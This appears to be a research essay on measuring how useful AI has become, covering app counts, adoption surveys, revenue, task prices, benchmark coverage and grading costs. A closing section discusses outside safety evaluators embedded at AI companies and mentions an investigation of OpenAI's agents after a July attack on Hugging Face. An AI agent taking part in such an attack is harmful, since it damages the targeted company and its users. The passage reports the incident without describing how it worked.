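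The researchers take this as evidence that people weren't finding apps that suited them better, but that conclusion seems too strong. The share of apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if monthly releases doubled over the same period, the number of such apps rose by a third. Some people may have found a better app without using apps more overall. New apps also compete for the same attention, so flat use doesn't prove they are bad.

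The boom also has a precedent. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) puts the record at more than a million new apps in 2016, long before AI coding tools. At the pace of its first six months, 2026 would only slightly exceed that. Appfigures counted 557,000 new apps for 2025, but it published that figure on 5 December. If the count ran up to that date, the full-year total would have been about 600,000, the same as Sensor Tower's estimate.

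Counts for Android agree less well. ITWeb's *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* cites Sensor Tower's count of nearly 1.3 million new apps on both stores in the first half of 2026. Subtracting Apple's share leaves about 120,000 a month for Google Play, twice the 60,000 that Demirer and colleagues found. They note that Google removes many apps, which makes its counts hard to interpret. An analyst following these numbers should therefore use one provider's counts throughout.

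New apps are also a small part of what developers send to Apple. *KI-App-Flut*, an article on the German site iPhone-Ticker, cites a developer's compilation of Apple figures that shows about 378,000 submissions a week for some 500 reviewers. About 25,000 new apps appeared each week in the second quarter, or 7% of the number of submissions. The rest must be mostly updates and rejected apps, so AI could be greatly improving existing apps without affecting the count of new ones. Some new apps wait weeks for their first review, a delay that better models won't remove.

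The quality of the new software is hard to judge. ITWeb cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-generated open-source applications, nine in ten of which had at least one security vulnerability. This shows that the applications are risky, but without the same check on software written by people, we can't tell whether AI made software worse.

Repository counts are weaker evidence still. Developers created over 121 million repositories on GitHub in 2025, the most in any year, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. But anyone can create one in seconds, and Demirer and colleagues noticed that many seemed to exist only to try out coding tools. Commits may be growing fastest of all. Claw Times quotes GitHub's chief operating officer as saying that developers and agents now make 275 million a week, compared with a billion in all of 2025, which is 14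 times the old rate if both figures count the same thing. But agents can commit after every small edit, so a commit may no longer represent as much work. Pushes and pull requests sent from one economy to public repositories in another grew by 16% in the first quarter of 2026, according to GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update*. At that rate, they would grow by only about 80% in a year.

### What national statistics can show

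Labour productivity, which is output divided by hours worked, is the last stage of the chain and the slowest to respond. Suppose software developers work 3% of a country's hours and AI raises their output by 30%. National output then rises by about 0.9%. Spread over two years, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which ordinary quarterly swings and later revisions can hide.

Part of the gain may never appear in measured output. A free app with no users adds almost nothing to it. Statisticians usually value software that a firm writes for its own use by what it cost to make, so if AI halves that cost, the recorded value can fall even though the software is just as useful. The benefit should appear later in what the firm sells, but it is hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

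Employment is no easier to read, because it depends on demand as well as productivity:

jobs = work that customers want / output per worker

If AI raises output per worker by 30% and cheaper software raises demand by 10%, employment falls by 15%. If demand rises by 40% instead, employment grows by 8%. AI is equally useful in both cases, so a change in employment doesn't by itself show whether the gap is closing.

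Young workers and recent graduates are the natural group to watch, because firms can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. Researchers can compare young people in jobs that AI can partly do with young people in other jobs. If employment falls 5% in the first group and rises 5% in the second, the relative decline is about 10%, but total employment may not have changed. AI may also not be the cause, since young workers suffer first in ordinary downturns, and technology firms were cutting back after their pandemic hiring just as AI chatbots appeared. A stronger test would compare firms in the same industry that adopted AI at different times, and check whether older workers in the same jobs were less affected.

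### Are the benefits only delayed?

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He and colleagues see a parallel with their company. Spending on information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s paid off only after firms had reorganised their work and people had learned new skills.

Such investment can lower measured productivity at first. If a firm of 100 people moves five of them from serving customers to setting up AI systems, it produces about 5% less with the same hours. If the new systems work, output rises later. Economists call this a J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs.

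There is some evidence of a delay inside firms. At the company with the doubling target, developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after they started using AI, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. But the models also improved during those months. Demirer and colleagues found that the benefit for early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model hadn't changed, showed no such growth. This suggests that better models matter more than practice, although autocomplete takes much less learning than an agent. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of practice. When they tested an invented model release in August 2025, its effect appeared as large as those of the real releases.

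The delay argument can be used to explain any absence of results, since flat productivity is consistent with both a technology that will bring benefits in ten years and one that never will. The computer is a favorable example because people remember it as a success, while few cite the technologies whose benefits never arrived.

Supporters can make the argument testable by predicting which measures should change, and when. Releases by developers who already use agents should rise first, followed by use of the new software, and then productivity at the firms that adopted early. The app data from Demirer and colleagues cover barely a year of agents, so flat use could still reflect a delay. If use were still flat after three or four years, a delay would be much harder to defend as the explanation, especially if early adopters had gained no more than everyone else.

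## What do adoption and spending show?

Firms decide whether to keep paying for AI long before it affects national productivity, and they can weigh drawbacks that benchmarks don't measure. After six months with an agent, a firm knows how much time its staff spend checking the agent's work and how often mistakes reach customers. If the firm then renews its subscription and gives the agent more to do, the agent is probably useful there, whatever its benchmark scores.

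But people's choices depend on much besides what AI can do. A price cut can increase use without any improvement in the models. Privacy rules can keep a hospital from using a system that works well, and advertising can sell licences that nobody needs. Out of habit, people put off trying new tools and keep paying for ones they rarely open.

### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Because of this break in the series, Poleg charts the two versions separately.

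On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in the eight months to July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The survey's estimates fluctuate a good deal, so the size of the rise depends partly on which weeks one compares. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share moved between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May.

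It is hard to say whether adoption has sped up. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share measured by the old question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. If it ended that year at about 10%, it had gained four percentage points. The share measured by the new question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That looks faster in percentage points (six a year) but slower in relative growth (35% a year). Both comparisons are doubtful anyway because the question changed.

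Firms' own expectations provide a better baseline. In a special edition of the survey between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Adoption then rose about as much as they expected. Firms' forecasts have been less accurate in the past. TechInformed describes a government working paper in which firms in 2023 expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. If agents had suddenly become much more useful in 2026, adoption might have exceeded firms' expectations, but it did not.

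The 18% is also a share of firms, so a corner shop counts as much as a bank. Weighted by employment, the share rises to 32%, so firms using AI have about twice as many employees on average as those that don't. In November 2025, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work, according to Allen. The surveys use different questions, but some of these people probably work for firms that told the Census Bureau they didn't use AI.

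The survey's main limitation is that it measures only whether a firm uses AI, not how much. A firm where one person asked a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as a firm that uses AI agents to process its invoices.

### Are firms making money from it?

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

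Agents may be paying off even though the share of firms reporting an effect is flat. A firm that gained $1 million from AI last year and $50 million this year would count as reporting an effect in both years, so the flat share suggests that no more firms are benefiting, but not that the benefits have stopped growing. Firms that have only just started scaling up agents may also still be paying to set them up. And if all the firms in an industry cut their costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices.

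Executives may not know how much their firms have gained from AI. In a press release from the freelance marketplace Upwork (2026), Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who advises the company, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives. Most firms in the survey reported little measurable impact from AI. A large saving in one department can be hidden by everything else that affects a firm's profit. McKinsey could learn more by asking the same firms every year how much they had gained, and by reporting separately on those that began using agents at least two years earlier.

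### How deeply do people use it?

Three measures reflect practical usefulness better than the number of users does. The first is the share of tasks that people delegate entirely to AI instead of working through them with it. The second is the length of the delegated tasks. The third is renewed use, or how often people who try AI on a kind of task use it for that kind of task again.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of anonymised Claude transcripts, classifies use as automation when the user hands over the task and augmentation when the user and Claude work together. In the September 2025 report, 77% of business uses through the API, which lets a firm's own software call the model, were automation, compared with about 50% of uses in the Claude app. This difference is unsurprising, because firms usually connect software to a model to run tasks without someone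 typing.

The share of tasks handed over whole has not risen steadily since then. Anthropic's March 2026 report found slightly more augmentation in February than in earlier reports, both in the app and through the API, even though Anthropic had released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, between its November and February samples. People were also using the app for a wider range of tasks, and they may want to watch more closely when trying something new.

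The result can also mislead because users move between products. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chat app and delegate 50 of them entirely. If they then move 30 of those 50 to a separate agent, the app is left with 70 tasks, 20 of them delegated. People are delegating as much as before, but anyone looking only at the app would see the delegated share fall from 50% to 29%. This is a reason to count tasks across all of a company's products and to report totals as well as shares.

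Anthropic's January 2026 report added measures of how complex the tasks were, how much autonomy people gave Claude and whether it succeeded. Anthropic gets these measures by asking Claude questions about the conversation transcripts. This is easy enough to repeat every few months, but the transcripts don't show what happened afterwards, such as a user finding an error the following week in a spreadsheet that had looked fine.

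Anthropic's June 2026 report, the latest in the series covered here, samples use down to the hour, classifies what each conversation produced and gives monthly figures for the API separately from those for chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. These changes should make future trends easier to follow, but they make comparisons with older editions riskier. The report also introduced a user survey. About half of some 9,700 respondents said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). People who answer a survey about Claude are likely to be keen on it, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI was saving them time. But Anthropic matched the answers with up to 20 of each person's recent sessions, so it can compare what people believe with what they delegate.

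OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports data on the move to longer tasks. The company's own staff kept ChatGPT as their default AI tool for the first few months after Codex came out, but have since turned to agents that can work alone for minutes or hours. The best measure of a task's length is the time a person would have needed to do it, not how long the agent runs.

There is less evidence on renewed use. OpenAI's July 2026 report *Work at the Frontier* compared business users' stated occupations with the tasks in their messages, and found that 16.8% of the messages were about work typical of another occupation. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) puts the figure at about 44% when generic tasks such as writing emails are excluded. Both figures can be right if about 62% of messages were generic. The researchers couldn't tell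 whether, for example, a marketer who writes code with ChatGPT was doing so for the first time or had done it for years.

In September, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) followed up by looking at which of these activities people returned to, and found that some stuck more than others. This is the right thing to measure, because a person who has seen the result and comes back has in effect accepted it. A simple version is

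renewal rate = users who bring the same kind of task again / users who brought it in the previous period

If 100 people try an agent on contracts in March and 60 of them use it for contracts again in April, the renewal rate is 60%. Following all 100 for a year would be more convincing than calculating this rate month by month, because the people still using the agent in December are mostly those it suits. Their renewal rate will look high even if nine in ten of the people who tried the agent gave up.

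OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) also provides data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work use in a year, while the share of computer tasks fell. Someone who asks for advice still does the job, so this looks like a move away from delegation. But the data come from consumer accounts, and programmers may simply have moved to coding agents.

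### What clients still pay freelancers for

Freelance marketplaces record what clients pay people to do when they could try AI instead. In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier: AI’s effect on freelance work* presents it as evidence of shifting demand, new combinations of skills and larger projects.

The two companies produced the study themselves, and both benefit if AI appears to create freelance work. They also do business with each other. OpenAI's *Upwork puts AI to work, uniting team members, operations and product development* says that Upwork, a customer, has become an "OpenAI shop". *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (Yeung, 2026) describes a joint training scheme and an Upwork app inside ChatGPT.

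*Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) compared job postings that involved AI with other postings in the same subcategory and month, using data up to April 2026. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects, but the hourly rates clients offered were only 1.5% higher. Among hourly contracts that led to paid work, the AI-related ones took about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. A project with 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would cost about 43% more, so most of the extra budget may pay for more work. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different sets of contracts.

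The longer hours may reflect bigger jobs, so they don't show that AI slows freelancers down. A chatbot connected to a customer database is a bigger job than a web page, even if both are posted in the same subcategory. The study also can't show what would have happened without AI. Finding out whether AI was doing more of the work would require comparing the hours that similar finished products took before and after freelancers started using it.

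According to Upwork's July figures, freelancers doing AI work earned 34% more per hour than those who didn't. Earnings and advertised rates are different measures, but the gap between 34% and the 1.5% figure for advertised rates suggests that much of the advantage comes from the kind of work people do. In generative AI and creative production, the number of new contracts grew 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell 13%. Together these imply that spending on such work rose about 65%, so an accurate report could emphasize either rapid growth or falling pay.

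Researchers from outside both companies have found signs of substitution. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared work that language models can help with a lot, such as translation, with work they can help with only a little, such as photography. Demand in the first group fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out, and clients there gave less weight to freelancers' credentials, ratings and self-descriptions. Cheaper freelancers won more contracts than expected from the earlier trend, by 3.2% over the whole period since ChatGPT's release and by 7.9% from mid-2025 to early 2026.

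This may mean that clients now find a cheap freelancer's AI-assisted work good enough, or that they do the hard part with ChatGPT and hire someone cheap to finish it. Either way, AI has become more useful to them. But models improved and their use spread over the same months, so it's unclear which made the effect grow.

The 7% is small compared with translation's exposure score of 0.8, which means that a language model could at least halve the time needed for about 80% of a translator's tasks. But the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the gap, because faster translators can lower their prices, and clients may then order more translations.

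### What revenue adds

Revenue shows that buyers expect AI to be worth at least its price. The usual figure in the news is the run rate:

run rate = latest month's revenue × 12

A run rate is more current than an annual total, but it projects one good month across the whole year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates are also unaudited. Companies can count subscriptions, advertising and one-off deals differently, and a company that sells through a cloud provider can count either the customer's whole payment or only its own share.

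OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September. If both figures measured the same thing, revenue grew by three-quarters in under seven weeks, which is suspiciously fast. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

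The AI Futures Project has linked revenue to the ECI. For a simple look at such a link, the table shows how many ECI points go with each doubling of OpenAI's revenue, if the 2024 and 2025 revenue figures are year-end values and the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year.

| Period | Run rate | Doublings | ECI points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 to end of 2025 | $6 billion to $20 billion | 1.7 | 14 | 8.1 |
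| End of 2025 to mid-August 2026 | $20 billion to $40 billion | 1.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| End of 2025 to late September 2026 | $20 billion to $70 billion | 1.8 | 10.4 | 5.8 |

The August and September figures are both unaudited, and they lead to different conclusions. With the August figure, the link between ECI and new business is about as strong as in 2025. With the September figure, each ECI point brings in much more new business than before, which would be a sign that capability is turning into use more easily.

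Even a steady link between capability and revenue wouldn't prove that better models cause the revenue, because any two things that grow quickly over the same years will appear related. Stronger evidence would be revenue from existing customers that jumped after large gains in capability and grew slowly after small ones. Tracking existing customers would also separate renewed use from purchases by new buyers, some of whom are only experimenting.

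### What does a completed task cost?

Revenue can rise because people buy more AI or because each task costs more, so one also needs a price:

price per completed task = cost of one attempt / share of attempts that succeed

If a model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds one time in four, each completed task costs $8 on average. A model that costs $3 per attempt but succeeds three times in four is the better value, at $4 per completed task.

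*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected past and present prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. It attributes a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms. That estimate is based on open models, where competition should keep profit margins down, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. The paper also points out that many record scores came from models that cost more to run, so the best performance may be getting more expensive.

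Such trends can be fragile. In Zhu's August 2026 analysis of price per completed task, the direction of the trend depends on the time window. This happens when prices fall for part of the period and rise for another part. Suppose the price per completed task is $8, $4, $2, $3 and $5 in five successive half-years. It fell by 37.5% over the whole period, but rose by 150% from the third half-year to the last. A cheaper version of an old model could cause the early fall, and a switch to a more capable but more expensive model could cause the later rise. Researchers should therefore report results for several windows, and separate the price of a fixed standard of work from the price of whatever the newest model can do.

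These prices leave out human time, which often matters more. If each attempt costs $10 to run and $30 to review, as in the earlier example, and half the results are acceptable, each accepted result costs $80. Cutting the agent's price to $1 lowers that only to $62, while raising the acceptance rate to 80% at the old price lowers it to $50. Falling AI prices therefore help most where a computer can check the work.

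### When use and capability part ways

Suppose a law firm keeps the same model and harness for a year, and its lawyers go from giving it 1,000 contracts a month to 2,000. The model hasn't improved, so the increase must have another cause. If the supplier cut its price, the lawyers may be sending it contracts that weren't worth the old price, and the acceptance rate should stay flat or fall. If the lawyers have learned to brief the model and choose suitable contracts, the acceptance rate should rise and the human time per accepted result should fall, which would narrow the gap without any progress in AI. If a manager ordered everyone to use the model, neither measure will necessarily improve, and use will probably fall once the manager stops checking.

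Suppose a new model scores 15 points higher on a benchmark of contract work, but the firm still hands over 1,000 contracts a month. The table lists five possible reasons and the measurements that would point to each.

| Why use stayed flat | What else one would see |
|---|---|
| The benchmark score is misleading | Little or no gain on hidden tests or in the acceptance rate |
| The work is better but not yet good enough | More near misses, but an acceptance rate still too low to save money |
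| The new model costs too much | More accepted work, but a higher price per completed task |
| The firm is slow to change | More accepted work at a similar price, and greater use by similar firms |
| The firm has no more contracts to hand over | Nearly every suitable contract already goes to the model |

Use may also look flat because it is counted in messages. If a better model needs one message for a job that used to take five, the number of messages falls by 80% even though the lawyers get the same work done. Counting finished contracts avoids this problem.

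National surveys can't separate these cases, because models, prices and habits all changed while AI use rose from 18% to 22% of firms. AI companies could separate them much better using records they already have. When a new model comes out, some customers switch at once and others keep the old one for months. Comparing how much work the two groups give their models, and how often they return with the same kind of task, would give a rough estimate of how much the better model mattered. Customers who switch early are probably already keener, so the comparison should start several months before the release. A company could remove that problem by giving randomly chosen customers the new model first, at the same price.

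## Which data sources can track these measures over time?

AI companies have the best records of how people use their models, but outsiders have to rely on regularly published data. To be useful here, a published series should cover a known share of real work, keep the same definition over time, leave the best models room to improve, and have numbers that someone other than the developer can check.

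### How much work do the tests cover?

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, compares AI benchmarks with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks in which agents do realistic work and the best models still have room to improve. An AI model matched each benchmark item to the O\*NET tasks it resembled. A task counts as covered if at least five items match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered.

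Five test items about contracts would be enough to count lawyers as covered, even though O\*NET lists 22 tasks for them, including drafting contracts, supervising legal assistants and presenting evidence in court. The share of work covered therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured by occupation or by task.

| Unit | Covered in Mercor's map | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Job families | 16 of 22 | 73% |
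| Occupations | 208 of 923 | 23% |
| Tasks | 924 of 18,797 | 5% |
| Working hours | Hours spent on covered tasks | About 10% |

The last figure is the roughest, because an AI model also estimated how much time workers spend on each task.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) had done a similar exercise with 43 benchmarks in March, in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They used GPT-5 to match about 10,000 test items to occupations and to 41 skills, such as getting information. In a check of 90 items, two people and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

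The benchmarks covered 56.5% of work domains (13 of 23 job families) and 85.4% of skills (35 of 41), and one matching item seems to be enough for a domain or skill to count as covered. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Mercor's 23%, which is a share of occupations. The comparable figure on Mercor's map is 73%.

Both studies found that benchmarks concentrate on programming. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the March paper, 8,622 examples matched computer and mathematical occupations, about 45% of all matches. Those occupations make up 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of matches, although 88% of its work is digital. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks per job family to reduce this imbalance.

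Only 0.3% of Wang and colleagues' matches were in legal work, but Mercor counts five of seven legal occupations as covered. These figures can both be right because Wang and colleagues' figure measures how much testing there is, while Mercor's measures whether there is any. Mercor also included its own APEX benchmarks, which test corporate law.

Mercor borrowed its matching method from the earlier paper, so the two results aren't fully independent. Both also rely on O\*NET, which is incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) describes a Stanford working paper that found 79 missing tasks by interviewing workers in just six occupations.

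Mercor supplies experts to AI developers, so it could sell work to fill the gap its map shows, where 90% of working hours lack good tests. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look too low, and it plans to add more. Measured coverage will then rise even if nobody writes a new test, so anyone tracking the figure over time should also ask for results from a fixed list.

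### How much room is left?

In August, Epoch AI described METR's time horizon as saturated. The ECI had shown much the same trend as the time horizon, so it is the natural replacement for measuring the pace of progress.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index are further from the ceiling, but perhaps not for long. The best automation rate rose from 4.17% in February 2026 to 15.8% in July, or by 1.46 in log-odds. At that rate, it would reach 80% around June 2027. The benchmark may last longer, because better working conditions in July contributed to the rise. But harder projects take time to collect. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* started with 550 projects from 358 freelancers and kept only 240.

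### Linking old and new versions

Replacing a test creates a series break, but publishers can bridge it by running at least one model on both versions. If A is an early model, B the shared one and C the newest, then

total gain = (B_old − A_old) + (C_new − B_new)

Suppose A scores 40% and B 60% on the old version, while B scores 35% and C 50% on a harder new one. The linked gain from A to C is 35 points, the sum of 20 on the old version and 15 on the new one. Comparing A's 40% directly with C's 50% would give only 10. Adding the gains in log-odds, which comes to 1.43, is safer because a point on a hard test may not be worth the same as a point on an easy one.

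A single shared model can be misleading, as Mercor's results show. Mercor extended GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, with private tasks and published five models' scores on both versions.

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
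| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The new version looks 13 points harder judging by Fable 5's scores on both versions, but 27 points harder judging by Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Fable 5 also moves from last place to first. Developers may have trained on the public tasks, or the new tasks may require different skills. Either way, no simple conversion between the two versions' scores will work, and finding this out required scores on both.

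When the Center for AI Safety gave agents better conditions on the Remote Labor Index in July, it didn't rerun an older model under those conditions to make the new scores comparable with earlier ones. Rerunning Claude Opus 4.6 with the $50 limit used for Opus 4.8 would have cost at most $12,000, plus grading.

The same check applies to Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark. Brand and Burnham put its top score in February at 30%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% in late September, but by then the benchmark was using version 1.1 of the tasks. The 45-point rise is a reliable measure of progress only if February's best model also scores about 30% on that version.

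When a survey changes a question, it can keep its results comparable over time by asking a random half of respondents the old version for a few rounds. That would have shown how much of the late-2025 jump in the US Census Bureau's figures on AI use came from its switch to a broader question.

### Why human grading is expensive

An automatic grader can mark a new model's work at little cost, but human graders have to repeat the work for each new model. On the Remote Labor Index in 2025, three people graded each project, spending an average of 11 minutes each. Grading one model on all 240 projects therefore takes 132 hours of work.

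Measuring change takes even more grading. Researchers would need to grade about 780 tasks a year to confirm the five-point narrowing in the earlier example, even if people and the automatic grader judged the same outputs and every acceptable output passed the test. At 33 minutes per task, one series would take 429 hours of grading a year. That would cost about $26,000 with graders paid $60 an hour, or about $170,000 with lawyers paid $400 an hour (both rates are invented).

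Running the agents can cost as much as grading them. With a limit of $150 per project, running Claude Fable 5 on 780 projects could cost up to $117,000. Tests of AI research are especially expensive because realistic experiments need a lot of computing power. Epoch AI adds that the most important AI research happens inside companies, where outsiders can't easily observe it.

### What only the companies can see

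OpenAI and Anthropic know which tasks customers give their models, how often people intervene and whether they return with similar work. They also know what their unreleased models can do. Public statistics can't replace this information. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that US federal data are fragmented and often late, and that surveys of firms aren't linked to data on what happens to their workers. O\*NET Center's *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* recommends how to build indices of AI's effect on occupations, which may eventually lead to an official series.

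Outside evaluators could make some company data more trustworthy. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing such evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to bring them in with "employee-like access".

Anthropic has largely followed through. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the METR team has company laptops and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may ask it to remove narrow categories of information such as customer data. It is less reassuring that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group.

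OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Apollo's team stays for only four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

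The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thinks only two of them are allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

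The agreements mainly cover whether models behave safely, so they may not produce data on usefulness. But METR's earlier report on Anthropic shows that evaluators with good access can also study the pace of progress. METR's current access there is probably broad enough to measure how much human time agents need, while OpenAI's terms are probably too narrow.

But access doesn't solve the shortage of human reviewers. Outside researchers had six days on site to investigate OpenAI's agents after the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said these analyses were often wrong or missed key details.

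### Twelve sources

| Source and publisher | Quantity | Frequency | Last update found | Independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | General capability | As models come out | November 2026 | Outside institute | Old scores change with each refit |
| Time horizon (METR) | Length of tasks models can do | Irregular | 2026; saturated by August | Outside non-profit | Unreliable above 16 hours |
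| Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI) | Acceptable freelance projects | Every few months | July 2026 | Outside testers, but Scale AI sells to developers | No bridge between set-ups |
| Epoch Automation Reports (Epoch AI) | Quality of work on Epoch's own tasks | Irregular | November 2026 | Outside institute judging its own jobs | Few tasks, one employer |
| Extended GDPval (Mercor) | Professional tasks | As models come out | Undated | Outside firm that sells to developers | Private tasks |
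| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | Banking, consulting and legal tasks | As models come out | September 2026 | Outside firm that sells to developers | AI judge |
| SWE-rebench (Nebius) | New coding problems | Every one to three months | Tasks up to May 2026 | AI company, but with public tasks | Small batches and a changed harness |
| Business survey (US Census Bureau) | Share of firms using AI | Every two weeks | July 2026 | Government | Doesn't measure how much firms use AI |
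| Economic Index (Anthropic) | How people use Claude | Every few months | June 2026 | Anthropic only | Changing methods and products |
| R&D Automation Index (Anthropic) | AI's role in Anthropic's research | Six months between readings | August 2026 | Anthropic only | Anthropic's own models rate the work |
| Agent task records (OpenAI) | Success by task length | Irregular | October 2026 | OpenAI only | Requests may get harder |
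| Benchmark map (Mercor) | Work that tests cover | First edition | October 2026 | Outside firm that sells to developers | Incomplete list of benchmarks |

Secondary pages can lag behind these sources. In mid-November, Epoch AI's page on the Remote Labor Index still described scores as low single digits, four months after Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

### The series nobody publishes

None of the twelve sources regularly compares an automatic grader's score with a qualified person's judgment of the same work. METR's maintainer study did this well, but only once, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeating the study every year with new problems would measure the gap more directly than anything in the table.

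Nobody publishes the human time per accepted result either. To publish it, OpenAI would need to measure the time people spend on briefing, review and repairs as well as interventions, and have people judge a random sample of the results.

The main evidence on reliability and renewed use comes from one-off studies by Rabanser and colleagues and by OpenAI. AI companies could calculate a renewal rate every month from their existing records and publish it without revealing what any customer had asked for.
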